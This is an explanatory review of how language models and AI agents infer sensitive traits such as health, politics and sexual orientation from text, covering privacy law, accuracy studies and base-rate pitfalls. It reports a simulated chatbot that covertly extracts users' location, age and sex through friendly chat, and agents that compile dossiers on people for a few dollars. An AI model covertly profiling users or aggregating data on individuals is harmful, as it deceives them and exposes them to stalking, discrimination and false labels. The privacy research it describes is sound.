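# Inferring sensitive personal data from text: the ethical risks, and how language-model risk taxonomies classify the harms

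## What is sensitive personal data, and what does it mean to infer it?

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Sensitive data is personal data about matters such as health, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation, which gets extra protection because misuse can do serious harm. People often state such traits themselves, but others can also work them out from things a person wrote, bought or clicked on for different reasons. Deriving a trait from information that does not state it is called attribute inference. Retailers and researchers did this with ordinary statistics well before chatbots existed. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce text of their own, now let anyone who can type a question do it.

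### A fixed list or a test of harm

The best-known legal definitions come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under its opening chapter, *Chapter I General provisions*, a person is identifiable if someone can pick them out "directly or indirectly", such as by a name, location data, an online identifier or facts about their economic or cultural identity. An account under a false name can therefore hold personal data. The same chapter defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including attempts to "analyse or predict" their health, interests or movements. The broad definition of personal data may well survive the current reform. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep it in their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, as White reported in *EU member states finalize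 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Within personal data, the GDPR singles out "special categories". *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits the processing of:

- data revealing a person's racial or ethnic origin
- data revealing political opinions
- data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs
- data revealing trade union membership
- genetic data
- biometric data, where the purpose is to identify someone uniquely
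- data about health
- data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation

Ten exceptions follow, including explicit consent, medical care, and data that the person has "manifestly made public". The regulation's preamble justifies the special treatment on the grounds that these kinds of data are particularly sensitive in relation to fundamental rights and freedoms. Under the preamble, a photograph of a face counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. The word "revealing" covers more than "stating" would, and courts have had to decide how much more.

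A fixed list is useful because a company can check its databases against it, but it can leave out information that is dangerous to reveal. The Article 9 list does not include bank details or home addresses, yet her address may be the most dangerous fact to reveal about a woman hiding from a violent former partner.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, instead defines sensitive personal information by the harm it could cause. Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translate Article 28 as covering information that, "once leaked or illegally used", may easily harm a person's dignity or gravely harm their personal or property security. The article's examples include biometrics, religious belief, medical health, financial accounts, location tracking and any personal information about a child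 under 14. They omit political opinion and sexual orientation, but the list is open-ended, so the harm test could still cover both.

China's test for sensitive personal information creates uncertainty, so companies have to keep reassessing the risks of what they do with data, particularly where they use algorithmic profiling, according to Conventus Law's *Sensitive Personal Information in China*. The Chinese authorities evidently thought the test needed more detail. They issued a recommended, non-mandatory national standard that refines the definition and took effect in November 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes into Effect November 1* (2025).

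Inference causes problems for both approaches. The legal scholar Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that once software can derive sensitive data from combinations of ordinary data, deciding which data to classify as sensitive becomes "nearly impossible". He is criticizing laws that protect some kinds of data more than others, but his objection may also apply to a harm test, because a receipt for unscented lotion can look harmless until someone discovers what can be inferred from it.

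### Inference and four things it resembles

Discussions of privacy and AI tend to confuse several different events. For example, a woman with epilepsy may prefer that only her family know about it.

- Disclosure: someone who knows the fact states it. Her brother mentions the diagnosis to her employer.
- Memorisation leak: a model outputs personal information that it stored from its training data. A relative once named her and her illness on a public fundraising page, a developer's web crawl swept up the page, and the model now produces the diagnosis when a stranger types her name.
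- Attribute inference: someone derives the trait from information that does not state it. She has posted that she gave up driving last spring, keeps a strict bedtime and leaves concerts when the strobe lights start. A stranger pastes the posts into a chatbot, asks about her health and gets the answer "possibly epilepsy".
- Aggregation: someone combines scattered pieces of information so that together they reveal more than each does alone. Her employer is on one website, her usual running route on another and her new neighbourhood on a friend's page, which is enough to tell a stranger where to wait for her.
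- Deanonymisation: someone links a pseudonymous account or record to a named person. She asks about seizure drugs under a made-up name, and a reader matches the account to her professional profile by its home town and turns of phrase.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, draw similar distinctions based on the model's role. It acts as a data store in a memorisation leak, an inference engine in attribute inference and a search engine in aggregation. In their example of aggregation, a query to ChatGPT's deep research tool turned up the name of someone's pet cat from a comment in a web page's code. The name matters because websites use such details in password-recovery questions.

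The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A memorisation leak starts with private data in the training set, so a developer can address it by redacting or curating that data, as *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) notes. Redaction would not protect the woman who wrote about strobe lights, because no sentence in her posts contains the diagnosis. An inference is also a guess, so it may attribute an illness to someone who is healthy. The events often happen in sequence. For example, someone deanonymises an account, then infers from its posts what the named owner never said.

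Researchers have mostly studied the privacy problems with tidier technical solutions. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorisation of training data or with cryptographic protection against direct leaks of users' chats. Attribute inference, aggregation and leaks through AI agents together accounted for the remaining 8% or less.

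### Lotion, coupons and Facebook likes

People in computer forensics and marketing have long tried to guess who someone is from the traces they leave, according to the systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* Writing was among the early sources. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a study of 71,000 blogs in which researchers inferred the bloggers' age and gender from both the content of their words and features of style, such as function words and parts of speech.

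*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a *New York Times Magazine* article, described the case that made the subject famous. Marketers at the American retailer Target had asked a company statistician, Andrew Pole, whether he could identify pregnant customers even if they did not want the company to know. Women who signed up to Target's baby-shower registry had volunteered their due dates, so Pole could see how their purchases changed as the date approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc sometime in the first 20 weeks. Pole used about 25 products to build a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate the due date. He then ran the program on every regular female shopper in the national database, which produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

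Most people remember the story of a man who walked into a Target outside Minneapolis, angry that his daughter, who was still at school, was getting coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager later called to apologise, the father apologised instead, because his daughter was pregnant and due in August. Duhigg heard this from an employee who took part in the conversation. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements were inaccurate, but declined to say which.

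There are good reasons to doubt that the model was involved. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports the view of Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to speak at the conference where the project first became public. Siegel points out that the article only implied a link between the coupons and the prediction. He adds that, according to the article, Target had started hiding its baby offers among unrelated ones, such as a lawn mower next to nappies. A mailing like that should not have alarmed a father. Target may have put the daughter in the wrong marketing segment.

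According to the statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky also cites, Target mixed lawn mowers in with its other offers because it knew that many of the women receiving them were not pregnant. Testing this explanation would require the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled as having a trait who do have it, but Duhigg does not give it. The 87% chance of pregnancy in his article is for a shopper whom a Target employee invented as an illustration. The method is therefore well documented, but its accuracy is unknown. People still use the story as the standard proof that such inference works.

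A year later, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) provided much firmer evidence. The researchers studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and their "Likes", the pages and posts they had publicly approved of. They built a table of users and Likes, with a 1 where a user had liked something and a 0 elsewhere. They then compressed the table to at most 100 underlying dimensions, fitted a standard regression for each trait, and tested each model on users who had not been used to fit it.

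| Groups to tell apart | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|
| African American and Caucasian American users | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Lesbian and straight women | 75% |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 65–73% |
| Parents together or separated before the user turned 21 | 60% |

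Hardly any of this came from Likes that directly revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the study labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The model relied on weak signals from popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, so it could still predict the sexual orientation of someone who carefully avoided gay content.

The percentages are values of AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a model ranks people. An AUC of 88% means that if one picks a gay man and a straight man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88 times in 100, compared with 50 for random guessing. It does not mean that 88% of the men whom the model labels gay are gay. The paper's own phrase "in 88% of cases" makes the figure easier to misread. Solove misreads the figure for party affiliation when he writes that the researchers inferred it correctly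 85% of the time.

The gap between those two readings depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait. Of the men whose orientation the study recorded, 4.3% counted as gay. Suppose a cut-off correctly flags 80% of gay men and wrongly flags 20% of straight men, which is roughly what an AUC of 88% allows. Among 1,000 men, it would flag about 34 of the 43 gay men and about 191 of the 957 straight men, so only about 15% of the flagged men would be gay. That is still more than three times the base rate, which may be enough for an advertiser. But someone who acted against a particular man because he was flagged would usually be wrong about his orientation, and Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions, "even if incorrect", could threaten a person's freedom or life.

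### Why a language model needs no special training

Both Pole and the Facebook researchers needed people whose answers they already knew, and a model built for the trait in question. A language model needs neither. It is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict which words come next. Weidinger and colleagues recount how larger models and larger training sets produced systems that could take on new tasks from few examples or none, so that adapting one to a new task only required wording the request. Guessing traits is one such task. People who write about their illness, faith or politics also write about the rest of their lives, and a system that predicts their words well has to learn which details tend to go together. A user can therefore supply a text and ask whether its writer has epilepsy without anyone collecting labelled cases, though the answer may be wrong.

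### What a risk taxonomy is for

A risk taxonomy lists the ways a technology can cause harm, grouped by a stated principle such as cause, actor or effect. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wrote an early one for language models, with 21 risks in six areas. They wanted to help organisations working on these models make responsible decisions, inform public debate, and guide researchers looking for remedies. They marked each risk as already observed or anticipated, partly so that people could act before harm occurred. Grouping harms by origin can also help, because one remedy at a shared origin may reduce several of them, although Weidinger and colleagues caution that a harm's origin is an imperfect guide to its remedy.

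A taxonomy's wording matters because people use it to classify real events. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, covers the Target story in an entry titled *Target Suggested Maternity-Related Advertisements to a Teenage Girl's Home*. The entry mentions the critics' doubts. It also places the family in Atlanta, which is where the fictional shopper in Duhigg's article lives. An automatic classifier has filed the case under a category from an MIT taxonomy that covers obtaining, leaking or "correctly inferring" sensitive information. Nobody has shown that Target inferred anything about the girl, and the category does not clearly cover a woman who got the coupons but was not pregnant.

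## How do language models infer traits from text, and how often are they right?

When a text contains good clues, language models usually infer the writer's sex and location correctly. They can guess an American's political party well above chance from posts that aren't about politics. The evidence that they can infer sexual orientation is much weaker. If a trait is rare, a model that classifies 90% of people correctly in a test can still be wrong about most of the people it labels as having the trait.

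### From a stray remark to a guess

A single phrase can be enough for a language model to infer a trait. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a commenter who complains about always getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 placed the commenter in Melbourne, where that manoeuvre is common. Other cues come from a person's history or dialect. Someone who watched the 1969 moon landing at age six was about 60 in 2023. A student who had to finish recruit school in Switzerland before university is probably a man, because military service there is compulsory only for men. Someone who ends sentences with "la" and "leh", and half wishes the country were still part of Malaysia, probably lives in Singapore. The team invented these examples to avoid exposing anyone, but kept them close to real comments.

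A cue helps only if the model has learned what tends to go with it. Staab and colleagues tested how much GPT-4 had learned by using census records instead of personal writing. They gave it a few facts about each of 1,000 foreign-born residents of New York, such as income and area, and asked it to guess another, such as place of birth. For place of birth, income and sex, GPT-4 was nearly as accurate as classifiers that the team had trained on about 100,000 similar records. GPT-4 had no such training, so it must have picked up the correlations from ordinary text.

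Some of this information is present inside a model before it answers any question about the writer. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tested this with SynthPAI, a public collection of invented online profiles with comments that language models wrote for them. After a model had processed the comments of 300 of these invented authors, the researchers sampled less than 0.2% of the numbers in its internal state. Using only those numbers, they estimated each author's age with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. Their estimates of sex, relationship status and education were also more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

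Researchers often have the model add a ranking or a confidence score to its guess. The model generates that score as text too, so it needs checking against the truth. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked for a score from 1 to 5 with each guess at a writer's party. GPT-4o's least confident guesses were about as good as a coin toss, while its most confident ones were right far more often. In a small pilot, Seki (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, had 15 ChatGPT users in Japan rate the model's inferences about them. The link was looser there, with a correlation of 0.41 between the users' ratings and the model's confidence, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

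The last step is to pool guesses from many texts by the same person. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Suppose a model labels three of someone's posts "Republican", each with a confidence of 1, and two "Democrat", each with a confidence of 5. A majority vote classifies the person as a Republican. Weighting each guess by its confidence gives Democrat, by 10 points to 3, and so does counting only the most confident guesses. This last method worked best in 10 of the 12 settings the team tried.

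Pooling posts helps partly because a few posts can reveal a person's traits, and someone who writes more has more chances to write one of them. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that links each guess to the posts behind it. For real Reddit users, the system typically cited about 3% of a person's posts. GPT-4o could recover the person's age or sex from the cited posts alone in 52% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the same number of posts picked at random.

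### The test on Reddit profiles

Most later work builds on a study by Staab and colleagues. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, taking comments only from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as forums for particular cities. The researchers read the comments and tried to establish eight traits for each writer, rating how certain they were and how hard each trait was to work out. They could see which forum a comment came from and, in difficult cases, use a search engine. The language models got only the comments and their dates.

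The team kept the 1,066 labels it was at least "quite certain" about and tested nine models on them. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its top three guesses was right for 95.2%.

| Trait | Labels | GPT-4's first guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
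| Age (within five years) | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income bracket | 40 | 62.5% |

GPT-4 was also about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the human labellers. Two people took a week, or about 112 hours, to label the profiles, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, and most of that time was due to OpenAI's limits on the number of requests.

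Since the comments were years old, the models might have memorised them during training. To check, the team gave several models the openings of 720 longer comments and compared their continuations with the originals. The models reproduced only a few widely copied items, such as well-known jokes and web addresses, so the results seem to come from inference rather than memorisation.

GPT-4's 85% accuracy applies only to traits that a careful human reader could also work out. Eight traits for 520 people would make 4,160 labels, and the team was confident about only a quarter of them. Nobody knows how accurate GPT-4 would have been on the rest. About a quarter of all the labels the team made were in its easiest class, where the writer comes close to stating the trait, for example by mentioning a finished Master's degree.

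Top-three accuracy is an even more lenient measure. Sex made up more than a quarter of the labels and had only two options, so two guesses would almost always include the right one. Excluding sex, GPT-4's first guess was right about 81% of the time.

The labels were also inferences, because no Reddit user confirmed them. When a second labeller reviewed about a quarter of the data, the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both felt sure of. But if the labellers and GPT-4 shared a mistaken assumption about how women write, their mistake would have counted as a success. A side test on Twitter accounts reduces this risk, because its labels came from a research competition. GPT-4 got the sex right for 90.2% of 1,900 accounts, split equally between men and women. The best specialised program in the competition had reached 82.2% on a similar set.

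The study shows that models can infer personal data cheaply, but none of the eight traits it tested is on the GDPR's list of special categories, which the law protects most. Place of birth, one of the eight, can suggest ethnic origin, though, which is on the list.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that secretly tries to infer a user's location, age and sex through friendly conversation. Another copy of GPT-4 played the user, with instructions not to reveal any of this information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Its accuracy for sex was only 67.9%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The team did not test the chatbot on real people, for ethical reasons.

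### Have newer models got better?

Published scores do not clearly rise with newer models. Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit data private and instead released 525 invented examples, on which GPT-4 scored 73.7%. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) later used the same examples as the starting point for testing a defence. Without the defence, GPT-4o scored 71.2% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.4%. These lower scores don't establish that models got worse, because the two teams may have run the test differently. In the 2023 test, for instance, GPT-4 also saw the question that each example answered.

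Scoring rules can affect reported accuracy more than the choice of model does. On SynthPAI, Yan and colleagues report 70.6% accuracy for GPT-4o, while Khan and colleagues report 88.7% for the same model. Both teams used a prompting method from the 2023 study, but Khan's team used a filtered set of 700 labels and accepted looser matches, such as the right region in place of the right city, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

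Larger models seem to infer traits better than smaller ones of the same design. In the 2023 study, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%. Other factors also matter. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of privacy attack and found that larger models leaked more training data, while how well attribute inference worked depended on the model and how its developer had trained it.

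The most convincing recent result comes from Khan and colleagues, who studied 208 real Reddit users who had declared their age and sex in the tags beside their usernames. The team removed comments that directly revealed either trait, leaving 93,591. Given a person's whole history, GPT-4o was right 92.1% of the time, although seven histories were too long for it to process. The study covers only two traits, neither of them very private, but it shows that the high scores of 2023 were not just a result of researchers checking the models' answers against their own guesses.

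Seki also had 15 people rate inferences about themselves. All had used the paid version of ChatGPT for more than six months, and they asked it to list what it had inferred about them from their chats. They gave about 72% of GPT-5.2's inferences a 5 or 6 out of 6 for correctness. The model did well on interests but badly on family, where only 45% of its inferences got a high score. It declined to infer a gender for 6 of the 15 but never declined to describe someone's personality or values. This is slightly worrying, because a vague description of someone's values is easy to agree with and hard to prove wrong.

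### Party politics in posts about cars and music

Lee and colleagues ran a large study of real writing to test inferences about political opinion, which is on the GDPR's list. They used 3,511 members of Debate.org who had named their party in their profiles and about 2,000 Reddit users, half from a conservative forum and half from a forum for Democrats. They asked GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether each person's views were closer to the Republicans or the Democrats.

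The team measured success with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of people given a label who really belong to that group. Recall is the share of the group who get the label. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The study averages the F1 scores for the two parties. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. If the errors fall evenly on both parties, a score of 0.8 means the model gets about 80% of people right.

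| GPT-4o's F1 score | From one text | From all of a user's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, non-political topics | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| Debate.org, politics | 0.711 | 0.750 |
| Reddit, non-political topics | 0.606 | 0.799 |
| Reddit, politics | 0.776 | 0.829 |

The model can infer little from a single non-political text. On Debate.org, an older type of statistical classifier did about as well as the model on such texts. Pooling across a person's texts improves the inferences, particularly on Reddit, where users had contributed to an average of about 23 forums each. Pooling helped less on Debate.org, possibly because users there had taken part in only about six debates each.

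On Debate.org, GPT-4o could tell a person's party from arguments about religion (0.742) almost as well as from arguments about politics. Science and health were the next most revealing subjects, while sport, music, fashion and films were the least. Within each subject, the model was most confident about texts that contained words such as "abortion", "climate", "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Democrats on Reddit used some of these words more, but both sides on Debate.org used "abortion" about equally, so the model must have relied on the surrounding text as well as the word itself.

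The score of 0.799 may overstate how well a model can infer politics from non-political writing. GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums into subjects by their descriptions. It filed "MarchAgainstNazis" under society, "climateskeptics" under science and "Anarcho_Capitalism" under philosophy, so all three counted as non-political. Lee and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained a filter to remove texts that looked political. With the filter, GPT-4o's score fell to 0.578 for one text and 0.722 for a user. The filter was not very accurate on Reddit, so some political texts probably remained, but the filtered scores still seem a better estimate of how much everyday talk reveals about a person's politics.

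The Reddit labels are another weak point. The researchers assumed that users belonged to a party if they commented in its forum and other members, on average, gave their comments more upvotes than downvotes. As a check, five members of the team guessed the side behind 50 such comments. Their individual guesses matched the forum 85% of the time, and their majority vote matched it 92% of the time. This shows that the comments sounded partisan, but nobody asked the users how they vote. The researchers did not show the model comments from the two source forums because those would have made the task too easy.

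The sample also includes only people who support one of the two parties. Many Americans support neither, and a model that must choose between the two will misclassify all of them.

### Health and sexual orientation

More private traits are harder to test, because researchers need writing from people whose traits they already know. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), research on attribute inference lacks real-world data. The 2023 study, the Debate.org study and *GraphProfiler* did not test whether religion, health or sexual orientation could be inferred. Kosinski and colleagues distinguished Christians from Muslims and gay men from straight men, but they used Facebook Likes rather than writing.

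Researchers have done more on mental health. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, cite earlier work in which models detected depression, stress and suicidal thoughts in text. Their own study tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on simulated chats. Anthropic's Claude played people from 240 profiles in an American health survey, talking about their troubles. The researchers told Claude to treat personal details as private and to be vague about anything too sensitive. GPT-5.4 then read each chat and guessed up to 21 of the person's traits.

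The model guessed about nine traits per chat, and 76.5% of its first guesses were right. It correctly identified the person's mental health conditions in 94.9% of the 234 chats where it made a guess about them. For sexual orientation, it was right 93% of the time.

GPT-5.4 guessed sexual orientation in only 43 of the 240 chats and was right in 40 of them (93%). Most adults are straight, so a program that always answered "straight" might have scored about as well. Readers would need to know how many of the 43 chats came from gay or bisexual users, and how many of those the model identified, to interpret the result.

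Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably overestimates how much people reveal about their mental health. They compared Claude's invented chats with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found signs of how depressed the person was in 86% of the invented chats but only 27% of the real sessions. Some of the three-guess scores are also misleading. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on distress, but the survey's distress scale had only three levels, so three different guesses would always include the right one. Its first guess was right 64.8% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

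### How 90% accuracy can mean 8% right

False labels were already a problem at the 4.3% base rate in the Facebook example, and they are a bigger one for rarer traits. Suppose that 1% of a population has some illness. A model correctly flags 90% of the people who have it, which is its sensitivity, and correctly clears 90% of the people who do not, which is its specificity. If someone runs it on 100,000 people, this happens:

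| | Have the illness | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,900 | 10,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 89,100 | 89,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 10,800 people flagged, 900 are ill, so the positive predictive value is 8.3%. The other 91.7% are healthy people wrongly labelled as ill. The model classifies 90% of the population correctly, which is less than the 99% that a program flagging nobody would achieve.

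Researchers often test on balanced samples, with as many people who have the trait as people who do not. On 1,000 people with the illness and 1,000 without, the same model would flag 900 ill people and 100 healthy ones. Its positive predictive value would be 90%. Nothing about the model has changed, only the share of people who had the illness to begin with. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

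With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, it gives:

| Base rate | Flagged people who have the trait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The problem is therefore small for sex and serious for minority religions, uncommon illnesses and sexual orientation. It is moderate for party affiliation in the United States, where the two main parties are similar in size but many people belong to neither.

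Unbalanced samples can also make accuracy figures misleading, which may be true of the 93% for orientation. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) guard against this by reporting how much better a classifier does than always guessing the most common group. To judge a claim about accuracy, readers need that comparison and the base rate in the population where the tool will be used.

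GPT-4 could pick out Melbourne, where only a tiny share of Reddit users live, because a cue can be far more common among people with a trait than among everyone else. The model in the example flags ill people nine times as often as healthy ones (90% against 10%). That raises the odds that a flagged person is ill from 1:99 to 9:99, which is still a probability of only 8.3%. But people in Melbourne may mention hook turns thousands of times as often as people elsewhere, and a ratio that large can overcome a very low base rate. A taste for a certain singer is too weak a cue to do so. Location and occupation often come with strong cues. Sexual orientation does too when a man mentions his husband, though he has then practically stated it.

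A cautious user can also get more accurate labels by acting only on the cases where the model is most confident. Suppose the model flags just 30% of the ill people but only 0.1% of the healthy ones. It would then find 300 of the 1,000 ill people, miss the other 700, and mislabel 99 healthy people, for a positive predictive value of 75%. This works only if the model makes fewer errors when it is more confident. The evidence for that is encouraging when the trait is political party, but there is little evidence for more private traits.

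### Can a model read orientation from language, or only stereotypes?

Traits like sexual orientation probably show in writing, though some people doubt it. Kosinski and colleagues found that Likes for popular pages carry some information about orientation, and it would be odd if thousands of words carried none. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, argues that deleting a patient's stated identity from a case description is not enough, because models can often infer sensitive traits from signals such as family history or the style of the account.

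Many of these successes may come from people stating their traits outright, rather than from how those traits affect their language. Agarwalla and Sayer trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments by people who had declared their sex, age, country and personality type. Forums about feminism were surprisingly poor for predicting sex. Comments on finance forums revealed more about their writers than comments on a forum devoted to one of the personality types, and the researchers suggest that this is because people asking for money advice write things like "I'm a single male".

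These tests also have a sampling problem, because researchers can check a guess only against people who have revealed the answer somewhere. Lee and colleagues admit that their sample leans towards people who are more willing than average to show their politics. The difference between people who disclose and people who don't could be much larger for sexual orientation. Openly gay people may write about partners, bars and Pride marches, while someone hiding their orientation has strong reasons to avoid those subjects. A model that does well on openly gay people could therefore fail on those who hide their orientation, who have the most to fear from a correct guess.

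The strongest argument for scepticism is that models reproduce stereotypes. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) compared the words that models use in stories about different groups with a survey of how people see those groups. Groups that the survey found were seen as less competent than others also sounded less competent in the models' stories. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Claude received a profile that included a person's orientation and wrote that person's side of a chat. GPT-5.4 then guessed the orientation from Claude's writing. If both models have learned the same clichés about how gay people talk, GPT-5.4 can use them to recover the orientation Claude was given, and its score would not measure how well it can identify real gay people. Tests on SynthPAI, which also consists of invented text, may have the same problem.

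The sceptics are probably right that nobody should treat a model's guess about a particular person's sexual orientation as a finding. But the claim that language carries no information about orientation seems too strong. A fair test would use writing by real people who had reported their orientation in a confidential survey, including some who are not open about it. The researchers would remove every mention of partners and communities, then report how many gay and bisexual people the model correctly identified and how many straight people it mislabelled. Such a test would carry privacy risks, which may be one reason researchers so often use invented data.

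### Who gets the wrong label

People are more likely to be falsely labelled if their writing resembles that of the group the model is trying to identify. The 9,900 healthy people labelled as ill in the example might include nurses, worried parents and people who write about caring for a sick relative. Similarly, a straight man with stereotypically gay interests is more likely to get a false label than one without them. If all his posts contain the same misleading cue, pooling them will only make the model more confident in the false label.

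Average scores can also hide large differences between groups. A model that is right about 95% of men and 75% of women scores 85% on a balanced sample, and so does one that is right about 85% of each. The F1 scores for party have the same limitation, because they average Republicans and Democrats together.

There is some direct evidence that classifiers err more in one direction than the other. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that after language models rewrote people's texts, classifiers more often labelled the writers as Democrats, even when they were Republicans. This effect was large and appeared with several models and several kinds of instruction. The classifiers also leaned towards labelling writers as male, though that effect was small. As more people use chatbots to edit their writing, accuracy figures based on old Reddit comments become less reliable.

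Training can also bias a model's guesses. Staab and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to guess "low income" when the right answer was "no income". They suspect this came from the training that makes models behave acceptably. Such a tendency causes errors mainly for people with no income.

Confidence scores may also be less reliable for some groups than for others. *Calibrated?* found that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion in a medical question distorts the accuracy of models' answers and their confidence in them. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" did not change the overall pattern. The study did not ask models to infer traits, but if the same distortion occurs when they do, acting only on confident guesses would protect some groups from false labels better than others.

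Lee and colleagues studied only English text and American politics, and they point out that the cues could differ a good deal in other languages and countries. For example, an opinion about public healthcare that suggests someone in Ohio is a Democrat is a weak clue to how someone in Norway votes.

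## What changes when AI can search the web or read a person's phone?

In the Reddit and Debate.org tests, researchers collected each person's writing and gave it to the model. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a search engine and work through a task in many steps, can collect the writing itself. An AI app on someone's phone hardly needs to search, because the owner already keeps photos, contacts and appointments there. In both cases AI reduces the work of investigating a person, and until now that work has protected most people's privacy.

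### Privacy that depends on effort

Practical obscurity is the protection people get from the work it takes to find and combine information about them. A woman's old forum posts, her running club's results and a friend's holiday photos may all be public. But few strangers have a reason to spend days finding them, realising that they concern the same woman and reading them closely enough to notice what they imply.

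*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts already treat the difficulty of gathering scattered information about a person as a form of privacy. In 2014, the EU's highest court told Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt. The notice was public, but a search engine let anyone combine it with whatever else was online about him. American courts treat long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though a passer-by could have observed each movement.

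An investigator has to find information and then understand it, and computers first reduced the work of finding it. *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier on Security, 2023) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and what they buy, from spying, which captures what they say. Spying had always needed human labour, and the article predicted that AI would change that.

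Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, sort exposed information into three levels, according to how much searching and reasoning it takes to obtain:

- Direct identifiable information is stated outright, and a keyword search can find it. Examples are an email address or a phone number.
- Contextually inferred information is implied by a single text or source, like the Melbourne location behind the "hook turn" remark.
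- Aggregated mosaic information appears in no single source. In one example, a student posts a conference's acceptance email with the personal details covered up, and separately mentions the food near campus. Together with the city shown on the post and the conference's public list of papers, this is enough to name the student.

The levels measure effort rather than danger. A phone number belongs to the first level, yet it may be what someone being stalked most needs to hide. The third level also covers both deanonymisation, such as naming the anonymous student, and aggregation, such as piecing together the daily routine of someone whose name is already known.

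Chen and colleagues also built an agent that starts with little more than a name and an affiliation. It produced profiles with over 90% factual accuracy within 10 minutes, for less than $3 each. That accuracy figure doesn't measure how private the information was, because it counts any correct fact, including a job title.

### Dossiers on consenting volunteers

Paleka and colleagues tested how much an agent could find out about people who had agreed to be investigated. The agent writes a dossier on a named person using only sources that anyone can query online. These included commercial databases and services that search past data leaks, according to a Russian news report on the study, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026). The agent had no access to closed government or company systems.

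The team produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers for roughly $100 each. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photos. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work.

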